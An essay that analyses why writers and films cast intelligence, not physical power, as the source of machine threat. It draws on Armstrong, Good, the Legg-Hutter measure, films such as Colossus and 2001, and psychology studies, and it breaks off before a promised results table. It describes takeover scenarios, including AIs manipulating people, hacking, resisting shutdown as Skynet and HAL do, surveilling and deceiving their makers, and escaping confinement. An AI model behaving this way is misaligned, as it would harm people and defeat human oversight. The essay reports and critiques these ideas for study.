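# Why intelligence rather than physical power is cast as the source of threat from machines

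## The claim and the words it uses

Writers who imagine dangerous machines, or warn about real ones, often attribute the danger to the machine's intelligence, meaning its ability to work things out, plan and foresee. They treat strength, armour and weapons as secondary, and in some versions the machine has no body at all. This emphasis appears in novels, films and serious argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Critics think it overrates thinking and draws attention away from harms that require very little of it.

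Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014) states the idea plainly. Armstrong, a mathematician by training, was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published the book. In passages that readers have copied into Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, he writes that the killer robot of the *Terminator* films frightens people because it resembles the lions, tigers and bears their ancestors feared. But he calls such a robot "nothing but an armed and armored bear", and argues that human intelligence has already achieved so much that bears are not the worry. He thinks people should fear something that can outdo them in intelligence.

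The contrast contains two claims. The first is that adding intelligence to a machine makes it more dangerous than adding muscle or guns does. The second is that intelligence can be converted into physical power, since a machine that starts out without muscle or guns is a threat only if thinking can get it some, or get it people who will act on its behalf. Armstrong expected this conversion to be easy. He thought superhuman skill in just one area, whether social, technological or economic, would quite probably let AI dominate the world. The Conversation's essay *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, which draws the same contrast, suggests some routes. An AI might grow rich by predicting the stock market, personally advise every human being and steer them one at a time, or hack most of the world's computers.

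Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares renewed the claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, of the institute that published Armstrong. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the book as saying that OpenAI and other companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. The summary doesn't mention robot bodies or weapons.

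### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good

Armstrong had predecessors going back to the 1860s, but they did not all fear the same thing.

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he began to write about machines that evolve, according to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*. A Christchurch newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863. In it, Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays among animals. He distinguished progress from size, noting that the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and was much smaller. He wrote that machines were gaining a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would be to them what intellect has been to humans.

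Butler's letter sounds close to Armstrong, but the mechanism in it is dependence, and no machine outwits anybody. More people tend machines every day, until humans are to machines what horses and dogs now are to humans. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He ends with a mock-solemn call to destroy every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun.

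Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, shifted the source of the danger to intellect itself. In a BBC talk of May 1951, he asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. He answered first that they would feel greatly humbled as a species, even if they kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments. In another talk from about the same time, he argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He thought they would soon outstrip human powers, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Writers on AI now call it a takeover when AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes.

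Turing may not have meant all this as a warning. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes both passages and reads them as satire with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing did think such machines were possible and hoped they would help spread power more widely.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made a distinction that looks like Armstrong's, half a century earlier. He wrote that the machines of Butler's day "involved only power", by which he meant something like engine power, while newer ones had some capacity for thinking and communication as well. But he argued that a machine could be dangerous without exceeding human intelligence, because it may act so fast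 that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished. He gave the modest example of a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also warned that machines pursue the purpose people give them, which may not be the one those people had in mind. If engineers trained a machine for war on games with badly chosen rules, it might pursue a win on points even if the country did not survive.

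For Wiener, the problems were speed, opacity and badly stated purposes, and a little machine thinking was enough to cause all three. His comparison with slavery came closest to the later view. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but he thought a slave could not be completely both.

The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the part of the argument that later writers relied on most. Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reprints the paper's best-known passage, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could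 design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. In this argument, the danger arises only if the machine doesn't meet that condition. Good, who wanted the machine built, is the closest of the four to Armstrong.

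### What the terms mean

None of these writers needed exact vocabulary to make his point, but the later argument does, because imprecise wording alone can make it fail.

Armstrong uses *intelligence* to mean the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of situation. *Capability* is what a system can do on a given task when its operators let it try, so a chess program can be extremely capable at chess with hardly any intelligence. *Power* is the ability to change the world as one wants. It depends on resources, position and allies as well as capability, so a dull king can have more of it than a brilliant prisoner. *Physical power* is only one part of power and consists of the direct means of force: strength, weapons, armour and numbers. *Autonomy* means acting without step-by-step human direction, which even something with almost no intelligence, such as a land mine, can do.

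By these definitions, Armstrong's remark that a single superhuman skill would be enough is a claim about capability. A machine that was superb at persuasion and hopeless at everything else would meet that condition, though it would not be generally intelligent.

*Superintelligence* is the term for a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized it with his 2014 book of that name, and Brundage (2015) defines it similarly in a review of the book. Calling a system superintelligent assumes that minds can be ranked, at least roughly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against a single scale of intelligence. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in patterns unlike those of people.

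Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection on their book's website, under the heading *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*. They argue that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there is no obvious way to say which is smarter, but if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand things, refusing to compare them starts to seem silly. That seems right for a machine that is better than people at almost everything. It helps less with a machine that is far better at some skills but lacks others, because the outcome of a contest with people would depend on which skills were missing.

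### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) tried to define the broad sense of intelligence precisely. They wanted one scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs with no body. IQ would not work because it only places a person relative to a population, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that takes in observations and acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. Armstrong's book contains the same sentence, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still examines it as one of the main attempts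 at a definition that would fit any system.

As a formula the measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The Greek letter Υ (upsilon) stands for the intelligence of an agent π. The sum runs over E, the set of all computable environments, which are those a computer program could in principle simulate. For each environment μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect. The total reward available in any environment has a finite limit. Rewards represent goals because nobody can count on explaining the task to the agent in words, which is also why animal researchers use food.

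The remaining term sets the weight of each environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes the whole formula as the sum of how well an agent performs in all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more. This preference for simplicity is a version of Occam's razor.

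Nobody can run this test, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable and the sum has infinitely many terms. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the definition as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest score by construction, but no real computer could run it in full.

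The formula separates intelligence from physical power. The agent only chooses actions, and whatever carries them out, such as an arm, a bank account or a missile, is part of the environment. Two agents with different scores therefore differ in how well they choose when they have the same equipment. The formula doesn't specify how much good choices help against an opponent with better equipment.

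### When the definition does the arguing

If intelligence means success at reaching goals, then "intelligence gives power" is nearly true by definition, because an agent that gets what it wants in most settings can change most settings as it wants. It is not entirely true by definition because Legg and Hutter's sum covers infinitely many environments and the actual world is only one of them, so an agent with an excellent total might still do badly here or start in a hopeless position. On this reading, the statement needs hardly any evidence, but it also gives hardly any information about a machine that somebody might build.

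If intelligence instead means reasoning ability, "intelligence gives power" is an empirical claim and could be false. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter paper on the same measure, also quotes definitions of this sort, including one that describes a general mental capability for reasoning, planning and solving problems. How much power extra reasoning gives depends on how predictable the world is, how long experiments and factories take, and whether people cooperate. Good defined his machine by its intellectual activities, so he would need a further argument to show that a machine that could outthink people could also control them.

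An argument can go wrong by switching between two meanings of "intelligence", skill at reasoning and the ability to achieve goals. For example, someone might argue that a machine is more intelligent than people because it beats them on tests of reasoning, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that the machine will therefore achieve its goals at people's expense. Each step sounds fine, but the switch leaves out the factual question of whether better reasoning brings general success.

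Sceptics make the same mistake in the common retort that a superintelligence would not run the world because professors do not. A professor may reason brilliantly but be quite ordinary at achieving goals across many kinds of situation. The example counts against the idea that reasoning alone brings power, but it does not show that a machine better than people at achieving goals would lack power.

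Defining intelligence by results can also produce odd rankings. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. If the measure were winning fights, Armstrong's bear might rank above an unarmed human. To avoid counting strength as intelligence, a definition has to hold equipment equal, as the formula does, but this leaves open what happens when equipment is unequal. Critics of Armstrong's view focus most on this gap between capability and power.

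### Three questions that run together

Debate about the claim mixes up why people find it gripping, whether it is true, and what effect believing it has. Armstrong addresses two of these together, saying that people fear the Terminator because their ancestors feared lions, and that they ought to fear intelligence instead. The first statement is a hypothesis about psychology, and it cannot support the second, which is about machines. A strong robot could be exactly as dangerous as it looks, whatever the origin of the fear. An idea is also no less likely to be true because it makes an entertaining story. Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

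The belief can change laws or mislead people whether or not it is true, so its effects need separate evidence. A regulator convinced that only a superior mind is dangerous might approve a fast, unintelligent autonomous weapon with little scrutiny. Another who thinks of clever machines as film villains might ignore a system that was getting good at deceiving its operators.

Armstrong's psychological account also does not explain why storytellers keep giving the machine a mind. If people are primed to fear size, teeth and armour, storytellers should have little reason to do so.

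## How fiction builds a dangerous machine

Many of the oldest artificial beings in stories are strong but not especially clever. Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, guarded Crete by walking around it three times a day and throwing rocks at ships that came too close. The Argonauts could not beat him by force, so Medea, the sorceress travelling with them, tricked him. In one version, from the ancient handbook called the *Library* of Apollodorus, she promised to make him immortal and then pulled out the nail that sealed his single vein. Medea has all the cunning in this story, although Talos must have enough of a mind to want to live forever.

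The golem of Jewish legend, a clay servant that usually cannot speak, has even less of a mind. In a version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem grows every day, until its owner can no longer reach its forehead to rub out the first letter of the word that keeps it alive. He tells it to take off his boots, and when it bends down, he rubs out the letter. The golem, which has no plan or grudge against him, turns back into clay, and the weight of the clay crushes him to death.

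Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", gave artificial workers minds and had them revolt like slaves. One leader, Radius, has a better brain than the other Robots and says he wants to be master over people. But the Robots also greatly outnumber humans by the time they revolt, and governments have already armed them to fight human wars.

After computers arrived, some of fiction's machine villains had no bodies. HAL 9000, in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship and kills most of its crew. The title character of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) runs the American nuclear arsenal. Skynet, the military AI in *The Terminator* (1984), also commands machines with bodies. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* recounts how Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, then sends an android back in time to kill the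 mother of the man who leads the human resistance.

The android in The Terminator is physically dangerous, like Armstrong's armed and armoured bear. He complained in The Conversation that it lacks extreme intelligence. That is fair, but the android is only there because Skynet sent it. According to Vice, Skynet turned on its makers after it saw that they planned to shut it down, which a bear could not have worked out.

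Dangerous machines in fiction seem to have changed from brutes to masterminds over time, but anyone can produce a neat trend by picking half a dozen stories. Two research teams have tried larger samples.

### What larger samples show

For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) chose 115 fictional AIs with the help of seven members of Japan's association of science fiction and fantasy writers. The AIs date from 1912 to 2019, and almost all come from Japan (55) or the United States (52). Of the 115, 93 first appeared in novels and seven in films. Two experts scored each AI on a five-point scale for qualities such as language, learning, consciousness, physical presence and friendliness to humans.

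The team then ran a principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores on which the cases differ most. The top combination, which the researchers labelled "intelligence", accounted for 24.4% of the variation. Language, learning, consciousness, range of abilities and connection to a network all raised an AI's score on this axis, while physical presence lowered it. A second axis, "humanity", accounted for another 19.0%. The fictional machines in this sample therefore differed more in intelligence than on any other axis.

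A further analysis sorted the AIs into four types, with average scores that run from 0 to 1:

| Type | Number | Example | Learning | Physical presence | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 18 | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

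The "buddy" type, which includes HAL, is an AI in the form of a tool or vehicle that works alongside people on a particular job. The infrastructure type, a networked mind, is the closest to what Armstrong fears. All its examples date from 1970 or later, beginning with Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net*, in which the AI consists of telephone networks. Osawa and colleagues connect the type's appearance with the spread of computers and telecommunications. The 1970 date probably depends partly on which works the experts chose, since *Colossus*, D. F. Jones's novel about a defence computer that takes over the world, came out in 1966.

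The friendliness scores don't support the view that fiction treats intelligence as the danger. The cleverest type scored 0.82, well above the dull machines, and being friendly raised an AI's position on the intelligence axis. The differences in friendliness between types were not statistically significant, so they don't show that clever machines in fiction are friendlier, but there is no sign here that they are less friendly. The dull machines also do plenty of harm, because they inflexibly keep doing what they were doing. Because the experts picked examples for variety and influence, the counts don't show how common each type is in fiction as a whole.

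Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, searched the Internet Movie Database for films about robots and AI and found 113. They ran the synopses, 565 pages in all, through Alceste, a program that groups passages by the words they share. It sorted 73% of the text into six classes.

The largest class, which the researchers named "antagonist", made up 27% of the classified text. Its typical words include *grab*, *fire*, *door*, *shoot*, *gun*, *run* and *truck*, and it consists mainly of the *Terminator* series, along with *RoboCop* (1987) and the animated film *9* (2009). The second largest, "support", made up 22% and is mostly *Star Wars*, with words about ships, fights and escapes. The smallest class, at 8%, has words like *computer*, *system*, *president* and *Soviet*. It includes *Colossus*, *2001* and *WarGames* (1983), which are among the best-known films about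 a bodiless machine mind.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. They measure shares of text, so a long series with detailed synopses counts for more than a single film. A synopsis also has to report what people do, and "Sarah runs through the door" is much easier to write than a sentence about what Skynet has foreseen. Humans also carry some of those guns. Still, the words reflect what the audience spends its time watching. The threat in the *Terminator* films originates with a mind, but it appears on screen as a large man with a gun.

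Explosions are easier to film than thinking, so a director whose villain has no body will usually still want it to cause physical destruction. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, connects the wars between humans and machines in blockbusters with science fiction's long interest in visual effects. She quotes Susan Sontag's 1965 remark that science fiction films deal with "the aesthetics of destruction".

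### What a mind adds to a plot

Physical menace works well on screen, but writers also give machines minds, mostly for the practical reason that a mind gives the hero an opponent to interact with.

A single conflict with an intelligent threat can fill a whole film because the threat can anticipate the hero's plans. A hero can run from a flood, climb above it or build a wall, and may die doing any of these, but the flood cannot notice the wall and look for a way around it. A threat that can predict what the hero will do may be waiting for exactly that plan. The hero then needs another plan, and the threat may have an answer to that one too.

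A thinking opponent can also hide what it knows. In *2001*, two astronauts who have begun to doubt HAL shut themselves in a small pod, where HAL can't hear them, and discuss disconnecting it. Kubrick then shows their lips moving in silence, from HAL's point of view. As The Conversation notes in a piece on the film, HAL can read lips. The audience learns this before the astronauts do. Alfred Hitchcock used to explain this kind of suspense with a bomb under a table, which the audience can see and the people at the table cannot. Unlike the bomb, HAL can think, so it finds a way round the precautions people take against it.

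The hero can also bargain, but only with an opponent that wants something. Either side can offer a deal, threaten what the other values or play for time. Only an opponent with wants and beliefs can be fooled, as Talos was by Medea's offer.

In fiction, intelligence can cause alarm even without strength. TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling conventions, lists the novel *Chrysalis* on its page about monsters that turn out to be able to think. In the novel, a commander grows more worried about a monstrous ant because it ran away from his soldiers. An ordinary monster would have stayed to fight, so he infers that this one can judge a situation and sends a legion to look for the nest.

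The philosopher Noël Carroll offered a more general theory in *The Philosophy of Horror* (1990). He argued that horror monsters are both dangerous and impure, meaning that they cut across the categories people use to sort the world. A walking corpse cuts across living and dead, and a thinking machine cuts across person and thing. Carroll also found that many horror plots follow the same course, in which a monster appears, somebody discovers it, the discoverer struggles to convince others, and they finally confront it. Discovering the monster and convincing others take much longer when it can lie and hide what it has done; HAL, for example, sounds calm and reasonable for much of *2001*.

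Carroll's theory explains why giving a monster a mind is so useful to a writer who wants the discovery to take an hour instead of five minutes. The theory doesn't require monsters to be intelligent, and plenty of them aren't.

### *Colossus*, move by move

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* is a good example of a threat that comes from intelligence rather than physical power, since its villain is a computer inside a mountain and cannot move. Nearly every event in the film is a move in a contest between Colossus and the people who built it.

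At the start of the film, Charles Forbin, the chief designer, walks through the machine, switches it on and gives it control of the American nuclear missiles. *Colossus*, an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, stresses that the transfer is irrevocable. The computer has its own reactor and is surrounded by a barrier of radiation, so nobody can walk in and shut it off.

Almost at once, Colossus works out and announces that the Soviet Union has its own defence computer, Guardian, which the CIA had missed. This is the first sign that the machine is more capable than its makers thought, and so far it has only been helpful.

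Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and both governments agree, each hoping to learn about the other's machine. The computers start with simple multiplication, which amuses the people watching. Soon they are using a language of their own to exchange mathematics that nobody in the room can follow.

The humans make the first hostile move by cutting the link. Both machines demand that it be restored, the leaders refuse, and each computer fires a missile at the other country. The humans quickly restore the link. Colossus then intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

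Forbin secretly flies to Europe to meet Guardian's designer, Kuprin. The computers find out, order Forbin home, and threaten Moscow to force Soviet agents to kill Kuprin. Colossus no longer needs both chief designers, and it puts Forbin under surveillance day and night.

Forbin lies to the machine, persuading it that he needs private visits from his mistress four times a week, according to RetroZap's *Colossus*. The supposed mistress is his colleague Cleo Markham. Colossus agrees but adds conditions. As Horror Guys describes the scene, the couple have to undress in the living room, where Colossus can check that they aren't passing notes. The lie works, and for once the humans have a channel that the machine can't monitor.

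They use it to discuss two plans. One is to feed Colossus a program that will overload it. The other is to replace the missiles' triggers with fakes during maintenance, which should take three years. Colossus orders both governments to aim their missiles at countries it does not yet control, which seems to help the second plan by giving technicians a reason to open the missiles. The overload fails, and Colossus has the programmers responsible shot. The work on the missiles continues, apparently unnoticed.

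Then Colossus addresses the world. It promises peace and plenty to those who obey, reveals that it has been watching the sabotage, and detonates two missiles where they stand, killing thousands. The film ends with Colossus telling Forbin that he will come to love it in time, and Forbin replying that he never will.

Every threat Colossus makes depends on the missiles. Forbin concludes that they are its only real power, which is why he wants to disarm them. Colossus uses its intelligence to defeat the attempts to take them away. The humans manage to deceive it only about sex, while it detects the meeting in Europe, survives the overload and lets the technicians waste their effort.

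The humans in the film give the machine physical power before the opening scene is over, so the film does not show it turning thought into physical power, the step Armstrong expected to be easy. The essay *Colossus* considers this implausible and finds the president bizarrely complacent about it. But there is a serious argument for why governments might do something similar. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told BBC Science Focus that armed forces would feel compelled to hand more and more decisions to AI, because any that held back could be at a huge disadvantage. That argument is about competition between people, and it would apply even to a fast machine of modest intelligence.

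In the later film *Terminator Genisys* (2015), as UT Austin describes it, Skynet instead enters the world's systems inside a popular operating system that promises to connect everybody's phones, tablets and computers. People install it because it is convenient. This is closer to the dependence Butler worried about than to a coup, although the film soon returns to fighting.

### Giving the humans a chance

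Colossus wins, which is unusual, but for most of the film it looks as if it might lose. Writers have to arrange for this to keep the audience in suspense. Carroll held that audiences feel suspense when the outcome they think right is unlikely and the bad one is likely, but the right outcome must still seem possible, because there is no suspense if the hero plainly has no chance.

A superintelligence is a problem for this kind of story, because it should be better than any human at foreseeing what the heroes will do. Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) is a comedy about this problem. A group of television writers want a superintelligent villain for their next season but keep failing to find a way for people to beat it. In an exchange reproduced on the blog The Wiert Corner, a writer named Max writes down a plan for the machine and shows it only to his colleague Gail, who is horrified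 and says nobody could stop it. Max then challenges Jerry, another writer, to stop the plan without knowing what it is, and adds that a superintelligence would have a better plan than his human one.

The demonstration is neat because people who face a cleverer opponent do have to defend against moves they haven't thought of. But Shepherd also wrote Gail's reaction. Unlike a plan on a piece of paper, a plan being carried out has to survive problems such as a late delivery or an accomplice who changes his mind.

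Most films give the humans a chance by weakening the machine. In *2001*, an astronaut can disconnect HAL by entering a room with a hand tool, and the ship has an emergency airlock that HAL can't keep shut. In *The Terminator*, Skynet has an army and a time machine, but it sends only one android after Sarah Connor, a waitress who has some chance of escaping it in a city.

The last two *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), make a machine dangerous in more elaborate ways. Their villain, the Entity, is a rogue AI without a body. Little White Lies' *Hollywood's enduring fear of Artificial…* describes it as vastly intelligent, omnipresent and delighting in playing games with its targets. It can imitate voices, and in Venice it poses over the radio as a colleague of the hero, Ethan Hunt, and sends him the wrong way. In the second film it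 takes over countries' nuclear arsenals one after another.

An opponent this powerful should defeat Hunt quickly. So the writers left its original source code in a sunken submarine, made a two-part key that leads to it, and gave the Entity a human agent, Gabriel, who fights for it and can be physically hurt. At the end, the Entity has to retreat into a bunker, where Hunt's team can trap it in a storage device. Tom Cruise can reach all of these objects, people and places by parachute, diving suit or biplane. People buy tickets for the stunts, and a contest fought entirely in software would have none. The reviewer for Seen & Unseen thought the second film warned about AI while playing out like a chatbot's script.

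In 2023, Empire listed AI threats besides the Entity from that year's films, including "The Heart" in *Heart of Stone*, "The Handle" in *Operation Fortune* and the robots of *The Creator*. The magazine asked Armstrong whether they were a vision of the future. He said that all AI films get it "really, really wrong", and pointed out that humans make these films, for humans and generally about humans.

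If Armstrong is right about what a superintelligence could do, films make their machines too easy to beat. But films also tend to give the machines missiles, armies or the whole internet at the start, so they skip the step his critics doubt most, which is how a machine would gain control of such things. A viewer who took these films as forecasts might underrate what a superior mind could do with good equipment and overrate how easily it would get any.

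A story can still be dramatic if the machine wins, as long as it could have lost. According to a Senses of Cinema essay on recent films about AI, bleak endings now often replace the happy ones of classical Hollywood. Its examples include *Alien: Covenant* (2017), in which the android David triumphs over the last human left to oppose him.

### Why the machine resembles a person

A plot needs an opponent with aims, and audiences know only human minds well. Films therefore give machines human traits such as pride, jealousy, fear of death or a pleasant voice. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts the "neurotic" HAL with Colossus, which it calls emotionless and arrogant. Arrogance is also a human failing, and a useful one in a villain.

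Hermann argues that people who want to tell dramatic stories need certain kinds of AI, such as humanoid robots and all-powerful systems, and that this need shapes the stories more than AI itself does. She cites a division of film plots into those in which an AI with a body tries to become more human or pass for human, and those in which a computer system wants to rule over people. The film director Willi Kubica told a panel in 2019 that an AI that learns and adapts is perfect for a story, because characters should always learn something on their journey.

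Her discussion of *Ex Machina* (2015) shows how this works. Nathan, a technology entrepreneur, has built a robot called Ava and invites an employee, Caleb, to judge how human she seems. Ava gets Caleb to fall in love with her, deceives both men and escapes. The audience has to know that she is a robot and then stop thinking about it, just as Caleb does. The filmmakers therefore avoided the metal and white plastic of earlier film robots and cast an actress, using visual effects to make her look sleek, attractive and vulnerable.

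Ava in *Ex Machina* may be the best film example of intelligence beating physical power, since she starts as a prisoner in a locked house and escapes by persuading Caleb to help her. But she also depends on her body, because Caleb might have felt less sorry for a machine that didn't look human.

According to The New Real Magazine, the habit of giving AI a human body goes back at least to the robot double in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) and is related to cinema's interest in what being human means. The habit also affects what films treat as the cause of danger. In *The Creator*, a review for *Physics World*, Rushman (2023) describes the usual plot, in which people create robots, the robots develop consciousness and threaten to take over, and people try to stop them. The danger in this plot begins when the robots become conscious. A machine could be highly intelligent in Legg and Hutter's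 sense without any consciousness, but becoming conscious gives it a motive that an audience can grasp in one scene.

Hermann goes further and argues that many of these machines stand for something else. She reads stories about all-powerful systems, such as Skynet and Colossus, as expressions of how helpless individuals feel before dictatorships and other large structures. She also quotes a reading of HAL as a metaphor for organisations that cannot admit their flaws and blame human error instead, as HAL does when one of its predictions turns out to be wrong. On this view, the intelligent machine often represents a government or a company, and the film is not a claim about computers.

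That seems right about many films, but a story can be about both the Cold War and computers. *2001* drew on what scientists believed about machines. Kubrick's advisers included Good, who had written about the intelligence explosion three years earlier, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, thinks that Kubrick was "seduced by a narrative spun by AI scientists". A film villain that behaves as Good or his successors expect adds no evidence for their view, because the writers may have got the idea from them.

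### Machines that frighten without thinking

Many fictional machines do not fit this pattern. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* project found AIs in films, books and games that serve as tools, supporters, companions and, in some cases, equal partners. For *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy* (2023), Hudson, Finn and Wylie had almost 100 recent works analysed because they thought familiar images such as the killer robot were too far from AI's near-term effects to help with policy.

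Some stories make a machine frightening while giving it little or no intelligence. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms where a vast machine supplies air, food and conversation. They come to worship it and forget how it works. Everyone who depends on the machine dies because it and the equipment meant to repair it break down, not because it rebels.

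*Fail Safe* (1964) does the same with nuclear weapons. A technical fault sends American bombers towards Moscow with orders that their crews have learned not to question, and nobody manages to recall them all. The blog Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024) treats the missile exchange in *Colossus* as a homage to this film. In both films the president loses control of American nuclear weapons, but only in *Colossus* is an intelligent machine responsible. The death toll on screen is much higher in *Fail Safe*, which ends with the president ordering the destruction of New York to persuade the Soviets that the attack on Moscow was an accident.

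*Fail Safe* is as tense as *Colossus* and has just as much bargaining and second-guessing, but it takes place between people. The president spends much of the film on the telephone trying to convince the Soviet leader that he isn't lying, while generals and advisers argue about what the other side will do. This weakens the idea that storytelling requires the danger to come from the machine's intelligence. A story needs intelligence somewhere in the conflict, but the opposing minds can all be human. Making the machine intelligent is convenient when the writer wants people to be on the same side.

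A story can also do without an identifiable opponent. *From Monsters to Mazes* (2024) proposes Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* as an alternative to *Frankenstein* for thinking about generative AI. A court arrests Josef K. without telling him the charge, and he spends the rest of his life trying to find out how the system works. The paper uses the novel to shift attention from a struggle for domination to the way AI can offer people more choices while reducing their influence over what things mean. This may describe some real systems better than Skynet does, but it would be hard to turn into an action film.

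In *Maximum Overdrive* (1986), Stephen King tried to make vehicles threatening while giving them almost no mind. Trucks come to life and besiege a group of people at a truck stop. But crushing people can fill only so much of a film, and the trucks are running out of fuel, so they demand in Morse code that the humans refuel them or face a machine gun. Reactor's reviewer recounts this with some exasperation and wonders how trucks would know Morse code.

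## Why a threat with a mind frightens people

Armstrong guessed that people fear the Terminator for the reasons their ancestors feared lions and bears, but size, strength and hardness don't seem to be enough, since King's trucks needed Morse code to be frightening. Psychologists who study reactions to robots and AI have mostly looked at how much of a mind people think a machine has. In their experiments, machines that seem to have minds often make people uneasy, though usually only a little. How dangerous a machine seems also appears to depend more on its independence than on its intelligence.

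### Agency and experience

People constantly judge what other things can think and feel, which psychologists call mind perception. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to rate the mental capacities of various humans, animals, God and a robot. The ratings fell along two dimensions: agency, the capacity to think and act, and experience, the capacity to feel emotions and have a personality. People tend to grant robots some agency but much less experience. In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) list self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought under agency. This makes agency broader than intelligence, since a clever machine might have no self-control or morals.

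Once people see something as an agent, they predict what it will do from what it wants. Gray, Yam and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of researchers watching chimpanzees at the Yerkes sanctuary. The researchers could easily follow the animals' behaviour when they could write that one chimpanzee was angry at another. Without such words, their notes became a list of movements that made no sense.

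People judge a danger differently when they think there is a mind behind it. A loose roof tile can kill someone, but it does so without intent, and the danger is over once it has fallen. Someone who throws a tile may throw another. People can therefore infer more about what will happen next from an intended harm than from an accident.

Intention can change how much an injury hurts. In an experiment reported in *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (2008), Kurt Gray and Wegner gave volunteers equally strong electric shocks. The volunteers felt more pain when they believed that another participant had chosen the shocks on purpose.

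A machine is hard to class as either an object, like the tile, or an agent, like the person who throws it. Gray and colleagues argue that people are fundamentally unsure whether to treat robots and AI as devices or as something close to the humans they replace. A description that makes a machine sound more like an agent should therefore make it sound more threatening.

### Machines that decide for themselves

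In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, from autonomy, which they defined as the capacity to govern oneself. Stories about AI usually combine the two. Autonomy in this sense includes choosing one's own goals as well as acting without step-by-step human direction.

In three pilot studies, 374 Americans explained what the two words meant to them, ranked the capacities that went with each, and tried out the texts for the main experiments. In the four main experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In one version, Corion could never turn itself on. In the autonomous version, it turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and spent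 a long time reading about wind and heat. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people."

The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

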